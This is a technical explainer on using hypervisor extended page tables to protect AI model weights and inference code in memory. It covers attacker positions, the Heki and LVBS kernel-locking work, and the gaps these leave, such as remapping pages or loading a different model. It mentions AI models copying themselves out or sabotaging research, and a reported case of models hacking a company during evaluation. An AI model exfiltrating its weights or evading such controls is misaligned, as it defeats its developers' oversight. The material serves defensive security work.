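# Protecting AI model weights in memory with a hypervisor: what page permissions and EPT traps can and cannot stop

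## Where model weights sit on an AI server and who can reach them

A large language model, like most modern AI models, consists mainly of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then hold nearly everything the model has learned. To answer a request, a server converts it into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights. The software that loads the weights and carries out the multiplications is the inference code. Part of it runs on the CPU, the server's main processor, and part on the GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic.

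Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so the companies that train models try to keep other people and programs away from the weights. One way to do this is with the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server and controls which physical memory each of them can use. For each page, a fixed-size block of memory, the hypervisor can forbid reading, writing or execution, or take control whenever a program attempts one of these. How well this protects the weights depends on where they are at a given moment and who is trying to reach them.

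A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, occupies 70 GB. This is modest, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. The 70 GB model fits in a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, which keeps the weights' path through the server short. In main memory, it fills about 17 million 4 KB pages, or about 33,000 of the 2 MB pages that Intel and AMD processors also support.

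### From storage to GPU memory

The weights start out as a file on a disk or a storage server, where encryption protects them well because a thief who takes the file without the key cannot use it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) defines five security levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. From the second level up, RAND calls for keeping encryption keys in a key management system and never sending weights over a network unencrypted.

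Something on the server has to decrypt the weights before the model can run. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, each multiplication needs the actual value of the weight. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but it is not mature enough for inference at this scale and speed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by researchers from RAND, the security company Irregular and elsewhere, gives the need to decrypt weights as the reason why guarding a data centre's perimeter is not enough.

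On an ordinary server, the inference code fetches the key, decrypts the file on the CPU and writes the result to main memory. This is the first plaintext (unencrypted) copy. It may contain all 70 GB at once, or only part of the file at a time if the code loads it in pieces.

The weights travel from main memory to the GPU over PCIe, the link that connects the GPU to the rest of the server. The GPU typically fetches them itself by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes main memory without the CPU carrying out each access. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a study of how outsiders could steal models from servers in use, reports that the link carries plaintext by default. In the study's tests, traffic peaked at about 6 GB per second while the weights loaded, on a link rated at 32 GB per second. At that peak rate, the 70 GB model would take around twelve seconds to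 cross. This brief exposure recurs every time the service restarts.

The weights then reach GPU memory and stay there in plaintext for as long as the service runs. Jain and colleagues note that a single deployment may answer millions of requests from the same resident copy. The GPU has to read the weights on every pass through the model, but inference never modifies them, so nobody has a legitimate reason to write to these pages during normal service.

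The copy of the weights in main memory may remain after they are loaded onto the GPU. Freed memory usually keeps its contents until something overwrites it, and operating systems often cache recently read files. Unless someone clears this leftover data, a server may still hold two plaintext copies of the model hours after startup. If a model runs on the CPU alone, as small ones sometimes do, its weights stay in main memory the whole time it runs.

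Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs that change where the weights are decrypted. In the first, a protected program on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. In the second, only the GPU can use the key, so the CPU forwards data it cannot decrypt, and main memory never holds a plaintext copy. Both designs rely on confidential computing, meaning hardware that shields a running workload from the rest of the machine, and in both the GPU still computes on plaintext.

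### Guest, hypervisor and host

Many model companies run their models on machines they do not own. In the arrangement that Jain and colleagues take as typical, the company rents GPUs from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The company controls a virtual machine and everything inside it. The provider owns the server, the PCIe wiring and the links between GPUs.

A virtual machine, or guest, is a software-defined computer that runs its own operating system on a share of a physical computer's resources. The inference code runs inside the guest as an ordinary process, alongside other processes. Beneath them is the guest kernel, the core of the guest's operating system. It gives each process its own view of memory and normally prevents one process from accessing another's pages.

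The hypervisor runs beneath the guest kernel. When the guest kernel uses what it treats as a physical memory address, the processor translates that address a second time to get the real one, using tables that the hypervisor controls. On Intel chips these are the extended page tables (EPT), and they hold the read, write and execute permissions that hypervisor page protection relies on. The main attraction of the method is that the guest kernel cannot edit these tables, so a rule written there can survive a complete takeover of the guest's operating system.

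The host is the physical server together with its firmware, its hypervisor and the administrative software that the provider uses to run it.

Not every AI server has all these layers. On a "bare-metal" server, which Jain and colleagues mention as an alternative to a virtual machine, the operating system runs directly on the hardware. There is no second set of tables in which to write permissions, so an operator who wants page protection there has to install a hypervisor beneath the operating system first.

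### Exfiltration and tampering

Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights off the machine, is a worry because it lets a thief run a model without paying to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to the estimate RAND used.

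Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without the owner's rules. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model's safeguards are often in the weights themselves, and that further training on relatively few examples can remove them while leaving the model's abilities intact. Tricking a model through its prompts causes bad behaviour only for a while, but an attacker who has the weights can make an unrestricted version and distribute copies that no one can recall.

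The size of model weights helps the defender. Weights are a large, discrete target that a company can keep on a few secured servers, while the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast while extending RAND's 2024 security levels to such know-how. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which is about catching weights hidden in a model's answers, also lists size as an advantage for the defender. It weighs this against the very large number of legitimate calls users make each day, because a busy service sends out a lot of data anyway.

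The size of a model can slow its theft if the outgoing connection is slow enough. The 70 GB model is 560 billion bits, which takes under a minute to send at 10 gigabits per second but six and a half days at one megabit per second. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for RAND's fifth and highest security level, makes a cap of this sort the last line of defence. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, even if every other measure has failed. The draft adds that the weights must be much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave, a condition that a 70 GB model meets less easily than a model of several terabytes.

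Page protection makes it harder for a thief to read the weights, and a cap on outgoing traffic makes it harder to send them out afterward. An operator could well want both.

Tampering, which is any unauthorised change to the weights or the inference code, gets less attention than theft. RAND deliberately limited its 2024 study to theft, though it noted that protecting a model's integrity also matters. If a model's safeguards are in its weights, someone who can alter the right numbers on a running server could weaken those safeguards while customers still use and trust the model.

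Tampering with the inference code may be worse, because that code already has permission to read the weights. An attacker who can rewrite it can make it copy the weights without breaking any read restriction.

The usual remedy for tampering is to check the weights before use. In a table of controls for model weights, RAND recommends hashes, checksums and digital signatures, which reveal whether a file differs from the one its owner approved. Such a check covers only the moment it runs. If someone later alters the copy in memory, the file on disk still passes. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect integrity as well as confidentiality, and they require GPUs and similar chips near the weights to run only signed code. They also warn that signing may not be enough, since an attacker could combine individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data.

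California's SB 53 addresses both harms. It requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill includes unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, among "critical safety incidents" when death or injury results.

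### Five attacker positions

RAND counted 38 ways to try to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery to a military takeover of the site. For judging a memory protection, the attacker's method matters less than their position, meaning which layer of the machine they control. Five positions cover most of the relevant cases. The description of what an attacker can reach from each one assumes a server with only default protections.

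1. An ordinary process in the guest. This could be a malicious software package, or a program that an intruder started through a bug in a web service. It sees the memory that the guest kernel gives it and, in principle, no one else's. The inference process is an ordinary process too, however, and it can read every weight it loads. RAND's list includes attacks in which a prompt causes the server to execute code, and an attacker who gets in that way may start out inside the one process that has the weights.
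2. The guest kernel. An intruder who controls it can read and write all of the guest's memory, and usually commands the GPU as well, through the driver. An administrator of the guest who can load new kernel code belongs here.
3. A device, such as the GPU or a network card. Devices reach main memory by DMA, which does not pass through the page tables that the CPU uses. A separate piece of hardware, the IOMMU, limits what they can touch, if someone has configured it to. The GPU needs no DMA at all to get at the copy in its own memory.
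4. The hypervisor or a host administrator. Whoever is here writes the tables that hold the permissions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider's staff may also have administrative interfaces that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines, even when they cannot log in to them.
5. Someone with physical access to the server. They can attach equipment to the PCIe link or to the memory itself. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that recovered a neural network exactly by recording PCIe traffic and touched no software on the server.

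Attackers move between these positions. A process that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel effectively gains the kernel's privileges, and RAND lists this kind of escalation among its 38 attack methods. So a defence that holds only against ordinary processes protects the weights only while the guest kernel remains secure.

The attacker may be an insider or an AI model. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders pose a significant risk. Thiergart and colleagues also count as insiders AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A model that can run commands on a server would typically start as an ordinary process in the guest, where a human intruder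 often starts too.

Published work on weight security makes different assumptions about whom to trust. Jain and colleagues trust the hypervisor and the guest, and worry about neighbouring machines, other customers' GPUs and people with hardware probes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want to keep the weights secret from the provider that runs the host. Thiergart and colleagues ask for chips that protect a model even when the host is compromised, someone is listening on the links between chips, or an attacker is taking the hardware apart. The same server with the same settings can therefore count as protecting the weights under the first set of assumptions but not under the other two.

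Hypervisor page protection therefore raises two questions for each attacker position. With permissions set on the pages that hold the weights and the inference code, can an attacker in that position still change those pages, and can they still copy the weights?

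## How extended page tables check reads, writes and execution

Each time guest software accesses memory, the processor checks the access against tables that the hypervisor filled in beforehand. It completes allowed accesses without involving the hypervisor and stops forbidden ones before they reach the page. Intel's *Software Developer's Manual* (2023) defines these tables and the rules for using them. The tables apply only to accesses by guest software on the CPU, not to DMA by devices.

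### Two translations for one access

Suppose the inference process, running a small model on the CPU, needs one weight. It uses a virtual address, which has meaning only inside that process. The guest kernel's page tables map this to a guest-physical address, which the guest treats as a real location in memory. These tables also hold permissions, such as whether the process may write to the page. If they forbid the access, the processor raises a page fault, which normally goes to the guest kernel without involving the hypervisor.

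If the guest's tables allow the access, the processor translates the guest-physical address through EPT. EPT is a tree of tables with four levels. Each table has 512 entries, and each entry in use either points to a table on the next level or gives the real address of a page. Say the weight is at guest-physical address 5 GB + 2 MB + 4 KB + 8 bytes. Counting entries from zero, the processor finds it like this:

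1. In the top table, each entry covers 512 GB. The address falls in the first 512 GB, so the processor takes entry 0, which points to a second-level table.
2. There, each entry covers 1 GB, so the processor takes entry 5.
3. In the third-level table, each entry covers 2 MB. The processor takes entry 1.
4. In the last table, each entry covers one 4 KB page. Entry 1 holds the page's real address, and the weight is 8 bytes into that page.

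A white paper that Intel lists alongside its manuals describes a five-level version for larger addresses, which works on the same principle.

Translating a weight's address takes more than four lookups because the guest's own page tables are also in guest memory. The processor has to translate the location of each guest table through EPT before it can read an entry there. With four levels of guest tables, this takes four rounds of five reads (four in EPT and one in the guest's table), then four more EPT reads for the weight itself. That is 24 memory reads before the processor can access the weight. To avoid repeating them, processors cache recent translations together with their permissions.

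EPT attaches its permissions to the guest-physical address, so they apply whichever virtual address a program uses. An intruder who controls the guest kernel can give the weight page a second virtual address and mark it writable in the guest's page tables, but EPT will still block the write.

However, the intruder can leave the protected page alone and point the inference process's virtual address at a different page. The process could then compute with other numbers while the real weights stayed unchanged in memory. Salaün (2023) acknowledges this gap in *Hypervisor-Enforced Kernel Integrity*, a proposed set of changes to Linux and its built-in hypervisor, KVM. The proposal lets a guest kernel ask the hypervisor to lock parts of its memory, but a compromised kernel could still map existing pages to any virtual address.

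Salaün suggests closing the gap with a newer Intel feature, hypervisor-managed linear address translation (HLAT). According to Intel's datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors (2026), the hypervisor picks a range of virtual addresses, and the processor translates them using a separate set of tables instead of the guest kernel's. The guest kernel then no longer controls which memory those addresses map to.

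### The three permission bits

Each EPT entry has separate bits for reading, writing and execution (fetching instructions from the page). An access succeeds only if its bit is 1 in every EPT entry along the path. A 0 in a second-level entry therefore denies that access for a whole gigabyte, whatever the lower entries contain. A hypervisor can leave the upper entries permissive and restrict access in the last one.

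Three bits give eight combinations, and two of them are never valid:

| Read | Write | Execute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No access. The processor treats the entry as absent, and any attempt causes an EPT violation. |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Read-only. Suits weights once they have loaded. |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Invalid. |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Ordinary data. Suits weights while they load. |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Execute-only, on processors that support it. Invalid on others. |
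| 1 | 0 | 1 | Code that the guest can read and run but not change. Suits inference code. |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Invalid. |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No restriction. |

Both invalid rows allow writing without reading. When the processor encounters such an entry, it raises an EPT misconfiguration, which always transfers control to the hypervisor. Unlike an EPT violation, a misconfiguration means that the hypervisor filled in the table wrongly, whatever the guest was trying to do. As a result, a hypervisor cannot use EPT to create a page that a loading program can write weights to but nothing in the guest can read.

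On an execute-only page, the processor can run the instructions but no program in the guest can read them as data. The hypervisor has to check a capability register to see whether the processor supports such pages. An operator might use them to hide inference code from an intruder, though code with constants stored among its instructions would break. They cannot hide weights, because the CPU has to read a weight as data to multiply by it.

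Weight pages have to be writable while the loading program fills them. The hypervisor then changes the write bit from 1 to 0, but a processor core that cached the old translation may still allow writes. Intel tells hypervisor developers to flush cached translations with the INVEPT instruction after removing any permission, and notes that other cores may also hold copies. The pages are not reliably protected from writes until every core that runs the guest has dropped the old translation.

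Adding a permission is less risky than removing one. If a core still has the stricter translation cached, the worst outcome is one unnecessary EPT violation, which clears the outdated translation.

### What happens after an EPT violation

When an access breaks the rules in EPT, the processor abandons it, saves the guest's state and jumps to an entry point that the hypervisor chose in advance. This is the trap, which Intel calls a VM exit. The processor also leaves the hypervisor a record of what happened:

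- whether the guest attempted a read, a write or an instruction fetch;
- which of the three permissions the address had;
- the guest-physical address and, in nearly all cases, the virtual address;
- whether the guest was accessing the page itself, or the processor was reading or updating one of the guest's page tables on the way there.

Some processors add what the guest's own tables allowed and whether the virtual address belonged to the kernel or to a user program.

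The record does not include the value that the guest was trying to write, so a hypervisor that needs this value has to decode the instruction. An instruction that reads a location and then writes to it is always recorded as a write, but whether it is also recorded as a read depends on the processor.

The record doesn't identify the process either. The saved registers show which instruction caused the event and which guest page tables were in use, but matching those to a process requires knowledge of the guest kernel's internal data. Salaün says this dependence could be a problem for an existing security tool, Bitdefender's Hypervisor Memory Introspection, because kernel data structures can change between versions.

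The hypervisor then has to choose a response. If it simply resumed the guest, the same instruction would run again and cause the same violation.

The hypervisor can refuse the access by sending a page fault into the guest, as if the guest's own tables had forbidden it. Salaün's patches do this when something tries to write to a locked page. In that early version, the guest kernel could not yet handle such a fault, so it kept retrying the write. The locked page stayed intact, but a usable system also needs a guest that can stop retrying and recover, for example by ending the process responsible.

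The hypervisor can also log the attempt, but it must combine logging with another response, because logging alone does not get the guest past the blocked instruction. Salaün left logging for future work, suggesting that reports of forbidden actions could help detect attacks.

To emulate a trapped instruction, the hypervisor decodes it, performs it on the guest's behalf and resumes the guest at the next instruction. The hypervisor can inspect or alter the operation first. But its own accesses do not pass through the guest's EPT, so the hardware does not stop an emulator from writing to a page that should be locked. The emulator has to repeat the permission check in software, and Salaün's patches add such a check to KVM before an emulated write.

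The hypervisor can also let the guest run the instruction itself. It grants the missing permission and turns on the monitor trap flag, a debugging feature that normally returns control to the hypervisor after the guest's next instruction. The hypervisor then removes the permission. It doesn't have to decode and emulate the instruction, but each access now takes two traps. When an instruction repeats an operation along a block of memory, the flag returns control after a single repetition, so one instruction that copies a large block can cause a long series of traps.

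While the hypervisor single-steps one virtual processor with a page's permissions relaxed, any other virtual processor that shares the same EPT can also use the page. To prevent this, the hypervisor has to pause the others or give the processor it is stepping a separate set of tables.

Finally, the hypervisor can stop the virtual machine by never resuming it. This is a defensible response to an attempted write to a page of weights, since nothing should write to those pages during normal service. But it lets anyone who can trigger one forbidden write take the service offline.

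### Delivering the event to the guest

Some processors let the hypervisor send some EPT violations to the guest kernel as virtualization exceptions, which occur only inside virtual machines. The processor writes essentially the same record as for a trap, but in memory that the hypervisor can let the guest read. Control stays in the guest, which saves the time a trap takes.

The hypervisor turns the feature on for a virtual machine, then uses another bit in each EPT entry to choose which pages it applies to. Setting the bit to 1 suppresses the exception, so violations on that page still trap to the hypervisor. The bit is 0 by default, which sends violations to the guest, so the hypervisor must set it on every weight page whose violations it needs to receive.

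The processor also guards against repeated exceptions by marking the record as occupied after it delivers one. Until the guest clears the mark, any further violation causes an ordinary trap.

Whether the guest kernel or the hypervisor should receive the event depends on the attacker. If an ordinary process attempted the access, the guest kernel is well placed to respond because it can identify the process and end it. If the attacker controls the guest kernel, the attacker receives the event, and the hypervisor may never detect the attempt. The forbidden access still fails because the exception does not change the EPT permissions.

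### Separate execute permissions for kernel and user code

With a single execute bit, EPT cannot let an ordinary program run a page without also letting the kernel run it. This is a problem for a hypervisor meant to restrict the kernel to approved code. Programs in the guest need their own code pages to be executable, and an attacker who has found a kernel flaw could try to make the kernel jump to one of them.

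Mode-based execute control splits the execute permission in two. The original bit then applies to kernel addresses, and another bit in the same entry applies to user addresses. The patches require this feature, which Salaün dates to Intel's seventh processor generation, Kaby Lake. The patches let the kernel execute code only from its code section, while user programs run as before. Without the feature, they would have needed an exception for the vDSO, a small piece of code that Linux places in every process.

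On a server that runs inference on the CPU, the code pages of the inference process would be executable for user addresses but not for kernel addresses. Weight pages would have both execute bits set to 0.

The processor uses the guest's own page tables to decide which of the two bits applies. It treats an address as a user address if every guest page-table entry on the address's path marks it as one, regardless of the CPU's current privilege level. An intruder who controls the guest kernel can therefore relabel a page as a user page so that the user bit applies to it.

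A separate CPU setting, SMEP, normally stops the kernel from executing user pages, but a compromised kernel might turn it off. Salaün's patches let the guest request a hypervisor lock on settings such as SMEP. The split execute permission is much weaker without that lock.

On AMD processors, the counterpart to EPT is nested page tables, and the counterpart to mode-based execute control is Guest Mode Execute Trap (GMET), available since the Zen 2 generation. Salaün expected the same approach to work on AMD hardware but had tested it only on an Intel CPU.

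### Page sizes

The walk through EPT can end at a page larger than 4 KB. A third-level entry can map a 2 MB page directly and, on processors that allow it, a second-level entry can map a 1 GB page. The entry that maps the page carries the same permission bits, which then apply to the whole page.

The 70 GB model needs 66 entries with 1 GB pages. Each entry takes 8 bytes, so the entries take up less than 300 KB with 2 MB pages and around 137 MB with 4 KB pages.

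Large pages suit weights because the whole model needs the same permission, but they work only if the weights are contiguous in guest-physical memory. A 2 MB EPT page covers 2 MB of neighbouring guest-physical addresses, and a guest kernel that loads a file piecemeal may scatter it among other programs' pages. If the hypervisor made a mixed 2 MB page read-only, those programs would fail when they tried to write to it. The loading program can avoid this by reserving large, aligned blocks and putting only weights in them. Otherwise the hypervisor has to split the large page into 512 small ones and set the permissions on each separately.

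Intel's sub-page write permissions divide a 4 KB page into 32 pieces of 128 bytes and let the hypervisor allow writes to individual pieces of an otherwise write-protected page. This could help where a small changing variable shares a page with data that should stay fixed. The feature does not work on large pages, and the processor may not apply it to instructions that make several writes. It cannot allow or forbid reads of part of a page.

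### Setting a permission versus trapping every access

The weight from the earlier example, at 5 GB + 2 MB + 4 KB + 8 bytes, is on a page that the hypervisor has made read-only. The last EPT entry for that page has 1 for read and 0 for write and execute, and the upper entries allow all three. An intruder has taken over the guest kernel and changed the guest's own page tables to allow all three as well.

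A program now reads the weight. The guest's page tables allow the read, and the read bit is 1 at all four levels of EPT, so the processor fetches the value without a trap. The hypervisor therefore has no record of the read. The check is the same for the inference process as for a program that is copying the model.

Next, the intruder tries to overwrite the weight. The guest's tables allow this, but the write bit in the last EPT entry is 0, so the processor abandons the write and traps to the hypervisor, recording an attempted write to a page that was readable but not writable. The weight keeps its old value unless the hypervisor performs the write itself or makes the page writable. If the intruder had left the page read-only in the guest's tables, the attempt would have caused an ordinary page fault inside the guest instead, because the processor applies the guest's permissions to the page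 before it applies EPT's.

Last, the intruder tries to run the page as code, perhaps after finding weights whose bytes form useful instructions. The execute bit is 0, so this also causes an EPT violation, which the processor records as an instruction fetch. If mode-based execute control is on, the user execute bit has to be 0 too.

A read-only page blocks writes and execution but lets reads run at full speed, without the hypervisor detecting them. An access traps to the hypervisor only when the page's permissions deny it, so to intercept every read, the hypervisor has to deny every read.

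EPT does not allow a page to be writable but not readable, so a page whose read bit is 0 must also have a write bit of 0. That leaves two valid settings, no access and execute-only, and both trap every read and write. A hypervisor can therefore trap writes to a page while allowing reads, but it can't trap reads while allowing writes.

The hypervisor has to complete each legitimate read, by emulating the instruction or single-stepping it, and then keep or restore the block on reads so that the next one also traps. If it leaves read permission on after the first trap, it can record when the page was first used but not any later reads.

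Hypervisors have used this sort of denial for ordinary memory management. They could mark pages as absent or read-only and use the resulting traps to find out which pages a guest was using. Intel presents accessed and dirty flags as the lower-overhead replacement. The processor sets the accessed flag in an EPT entry when it uses the entry, and the dirty flag when the guest writes to the page. The hypervisor can read the flags at any time without having to trap the guest's accesses.

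With page-modification logging, the processor adds a page's address to a list of up to 512 entries when the page's dirty flag changes from 0 to 1. A trap occurs only when the list is full. The processor keeps no equivalent list for reads.

An accessed flag shows only that something has used the page since the hypervisor last cleared the flag. It does not show which program used the page, how often, or how much of it the program read. If the model runs on the CPU, inference repeatedly sets the flags on the weight pages, so the flags would look the same if a thief were also reading those pages.

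## Blocking changes to weights and inference code

Inference never writes to the weights and rarely changes its own code, so a hypervisor can block writes to both with little disruption. Page permissions therefore work better against tampering than against other threats.

After the weights and code are loaded, the hypervisor makes the weight pages read-only and the code pages readable and executable. An intruder who later takes over the guest kernel cannot undo this by rewriting the guest's page tables or by clearing the write-protect flag in control register CR0. That flag normally makes the kernel respect read-only pages in the guest's page tables.

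Once every core has dropped its old address translations, and for as long as the hypervisor keeps the write bit at 0, no instruction that guest software runs on the CPU, even in the guest kernel, can change the contents of a locked page. This guarantee does not cover writes by devices, bit flips or the copy of the weights in GPU memory. On a typical GPU server, it therefore applies to any copy of the weights in main memory and to the part of the inference code that runs on the CPU.

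The guarantee is useful only under four conditions:

1. The guest starts clean. If an intruder already controls the guest kernel when the weights load, the lock may preserve whatever the intruder put there. Salaün requires a guest kernel that its owner can trust at boot, before it starts any user process or receives a malicious network packet. Secure boot, in which each piece of startup software checks the signature of the next, is one way to get this.
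2. Something verifies the contents of the pages. A lock preserves the wrong numbers as well as the right ones.
3. The hypervisor is sound. Whoever controls it can clear or set any permission.
4. The permissions stay locked. If the guest kernel can have a page unlocked just by asking, so can an intruder who controls the guest kernel.

### Windows virtualization-based security

Operating-system developers have worked on these conditions for years, because a kernel's code also needs protection from a compromised kernel. For Windows, Microsoft developed virtualization-based security (VBS), which uses the company's Hyper-V hypervisor to divide a single virtual machine into virtual trust levels. Windows and its programs run at level 0, and a much smaller secure kernel runs at level 1.

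Vu's *Linux Virtualization Based Security (LVBS)* explains that Hyper-V gives each level its own processor state and memory permissions. Level 1 can restrict what level 0 may do with memory, and Hyper-V enforces those restrictions through EPT or AMD's equivalent.

Hypervisor-protected code integrity (HVCI), a feature of VBS, moves the decision about what may run as kernel code into level 1. A driver's pages become executable in the kernel only after the secure kernel has checked the driver's signature, and no kernel page is writable and executable at the same time. A companion component, HyperGuard, monitors and protects kernel code and data, according to Salaün.

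An intruder in the Windows kernel can't switch the protection off from there, because the code that controls it is in memory that the kernel can't write to.

### Heki

Salaün's patches for Linux and KVM, known as Heki, were meant to give Linux guests some of the same protection. The threat model is mainly an ordinary process that exploits a kernel flaw to gain privileges, but it also includes malformed network packets and disk contents. Salaün treats the kernel as sound at boot and "partially malicious" after that. Blocking new kernel code is intended only to make an attack harder, perhaps hard enough that the attacker gives up.

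In the first version, from May 2023, the guest kernel locks its own pages by making a hypercall, a direct request to the hypervisor. The hypercall can make KVM forbid writes to a range of pages or allow kernel execution only from certain pages. The kernel applies these restrictions to its code and constant data, and Salaün provides no way to reverse them.

Heki also pins control registers, which means KVM blocks changes to selected flags in them. These flags include SMEP, the write-protect flag and a setting that limits the kernel's access to user pages. Pinning them protects the guest kernel's own defences, and isn't needed to keep weight pages locked in EPT.

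Permanent locks were too rigid for Linux, which modifies its own code while it runs. It loads modules (pieces of kernel code such as drivers), inserts probes for debugging, and compiles small eBPF programs into machine code. The second version, from November 2023, therefore distinguishes immutable permissions from those the guest can change later.

Because the permissions can change, every change needs authentication. Otherwise, a compromised kernel could request any change it wants. Salaün left this problem open. Something outside the guest kernel could check a module's signature, but a request to insert a probe has no equivalent to check. The second version relied on the guest to authenticate its own executable code. It also kept the main kernel code immutable, which ruled out probes there.

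In the third version, from May 2024, Salaün reduced the patches to register pinning and the interface for requesting it. He still described them as "not ready for mainline yet" (mainline is the official Linux source). Memory protection, the part that would matter for weights, was to follow in a separate series.

### The maintainers' objections

Sean Christopherson, a KVM maintainer, objected more to the design than to the goal. In a May 2023 discussion of Salaün's patches, he argued that the host program that manages the virtual machine, such as QEMU, should decide what to lock, and that KVM should provide only the low-level mechanism.

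Restarts were a large part of the reason. A guest that reboots, or jumps straight into a new kernel with Linux's kexec feature, needs its memory and registers unlocked again, so there has to be a way to tell a legitimate restart from an attacker's attempt to remove the locks. Christopherson (2024), in *KVM*, recalled that this problem had helped stall an earlier Intel patch series on register pinning. He saw no sensible way to handle it without a far more sophisticated policy than KVM would accept.

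Christopherson proposed bringing trust levels to KVM instead. The guest kernel would give up some of its privileges to a level above it, and the code that handles restarts could move there too. That level could check the new kernel before removing the protection.

Trust levels are attractive because they would let the guest's owner change the policy without waiting for the cloud provider to update the host. When asked whether KVM would accept only this approach, Christopherson replied "Probably?" and called merging Heki as it stood "far from a done deal". Trust levels would take much more initial work, but other groups already wanted them for other purposes.

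### Linux Virtualization Based Security

Linux Virtualization Based Security (LVBS), another Microsoft project, already uses trust levels. It runs on Hyper-V, with the ordinary Linux kernel at level 0 and a secure Linux kernel at level 1. Its designers want the part inside Linux to work with any hypervisor, and Heki provides that common layer.

LVBS sets its permissions just before Linux starts init, the first user process. As Vu describes it, kernel code becomes readable and executable by the kernel, and constant data becomes read-only. Level 0 loses all access to level 1's memory. All other memory stays readable and writable, and user programs can execute code from it, but the kernel cannot.

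The guest then signals the end of boot. After that, the secure kernel rejects the calls that set up the initial protections, and every later change to EPT needs authentication. If something at level 0 breaks a rule, the secure kernel sends a fault to level 0, which kills the responsible thread or, in some configurations, crashes the whole guest kernel.

*Linux Virtualization Based Security* (Gopinath, 2025) assumes a stronger attacker than "partially malicious" suggests. It treats the guest kernel as compromised from the moment the first unverified user process starts. The hypervisor, host operating system and hardware remain in the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

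### Where the Linux work stands in 2026

Linux 7.2, released in August 2026, includes KVM support for mode-based execute control and AMD's counterpart, GMET (Bonzini, 2026, *KVM changes for Linux 7.2*; Linuxiac, *Linux Kernel 7.2 Released with Btrfs, Scheduler, and Networking Improvements*).

KVM's new support for mode-based execute control mainly helps guests that run their own hypervisor, such as Windows with VBS turned on. Kohler (2025), in *KVM*, reported up to 24 times fewer traps for Windows guests running HVCI once KVM exposed the feature to them. KVM also turns it on for ordinary guests, but Bonzini, in *KVM*, notes that only guests running under a nested hypervisor use it fully. Bonzini's summary of the 7.2 changes lists no equivalent of Heki's request to lock memory, so an ordinary Linux guest has the feature turned on but no way to use it to protect itself.

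In the summer of 2026, KVM support for trust levels existed only as patches. It depends on "planes", KVM's name for separate privilege levels within one virtual machine. Rödel posted *KVM Planes + SEV-SNP Support*, a series of 60 patches, in June. In July, Bottomley (2026) wrote in *kvm* that Microsoft cared only that planes could emulate the Hyper-V design. Another developer in the discussion thought separate memory permissions for each plane should be enough for this, but the patches for read, write and execute permissions were still changing.

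Nambakam's *VBS/VSM-on-KVM*, posted in August as a request for comments, is the QEMU half of a VBS-style environment built on planes. A 42-patch series that appears to be the kernel half went out around the same time, but syzbot (2026), an automatic kernel tester, could not find a version of Linux that the patches applied to.

Microsoft is also developing LiteBox, a small library that provides operating-system functions to isolated applications and could run in such an environment. Linuxiac's *Microsoft Releases LiteBox 0.1, a Rust-Based Sandboxing Library OS* (2026) reports that LVBS is listed among LiteBox's supported uses. LiteBox's interfaces may still change.

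Windows already supports hypervisor-locked kernel code. On Linux, an operator would have to maintain code from outside the mainline kernel to get it.

### From kernels to weights

Microsoft built all three systems to protect kernels. Gopinath also proposes using the protected environment for secure logging, key management and credential management, but not for model weights. It is unclear whether anyone has published a system that applies these locks to weights, so their value for weights is mostly inferred from how they treat kernel code.

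EPT permissions work the same way on a page of weights as on a page of kernel constants, so the same hardware protection works for both. However, LVBS locks kernel code before any user process runs, while the guest kernel is still trustworthy. A user process loads the weights later, when the kernel may already be compromised under LVBS's threat model. Loading a model therefore needs the same kind of independent check as loading a kernel module after boot.

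The inference code also needs a new rule, because on the CPU it is normally a user program, and LVBS lets user programs execute from any ordinary page. A system for AI servers would have to lock the inference program's code and, ideally, stop the guest from executing any unapproved user page. Otherwise an intruder could start a second inference program alongside the locked one. Such a rule would be burdensome on a desktop computer, where people often install new software, but it is more practical on a virtual machine that serves one model, which runs a small, fixed set of programs.

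### What a compromised guest kernel can still change

An intruder who controls the guest kernel may be able to change the answers that users get without altering a single locked page.

The most direct way around these protections is to load a different model. A compromised guest kernel can put other weights in ordinary memory, start another copy of the inference program and send users' requests there, leaving the approved weights intact but unused. EPT permissions cannot prevent this because they restrict what software may do with a page but cannot make software use it. Detecting the switch requires a check from outside the guest kernel, such as sending the service test prompts with known answers.

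In a remapping attack, the guest kernel points the approved inference program's virtual addresses at other pages while the program keeps running. Intel's HLAT feature prevents this for any range of virtual addresses that the hypervisor translates with its own tables, but Salaün did not use it in either Heki version that protected memory.

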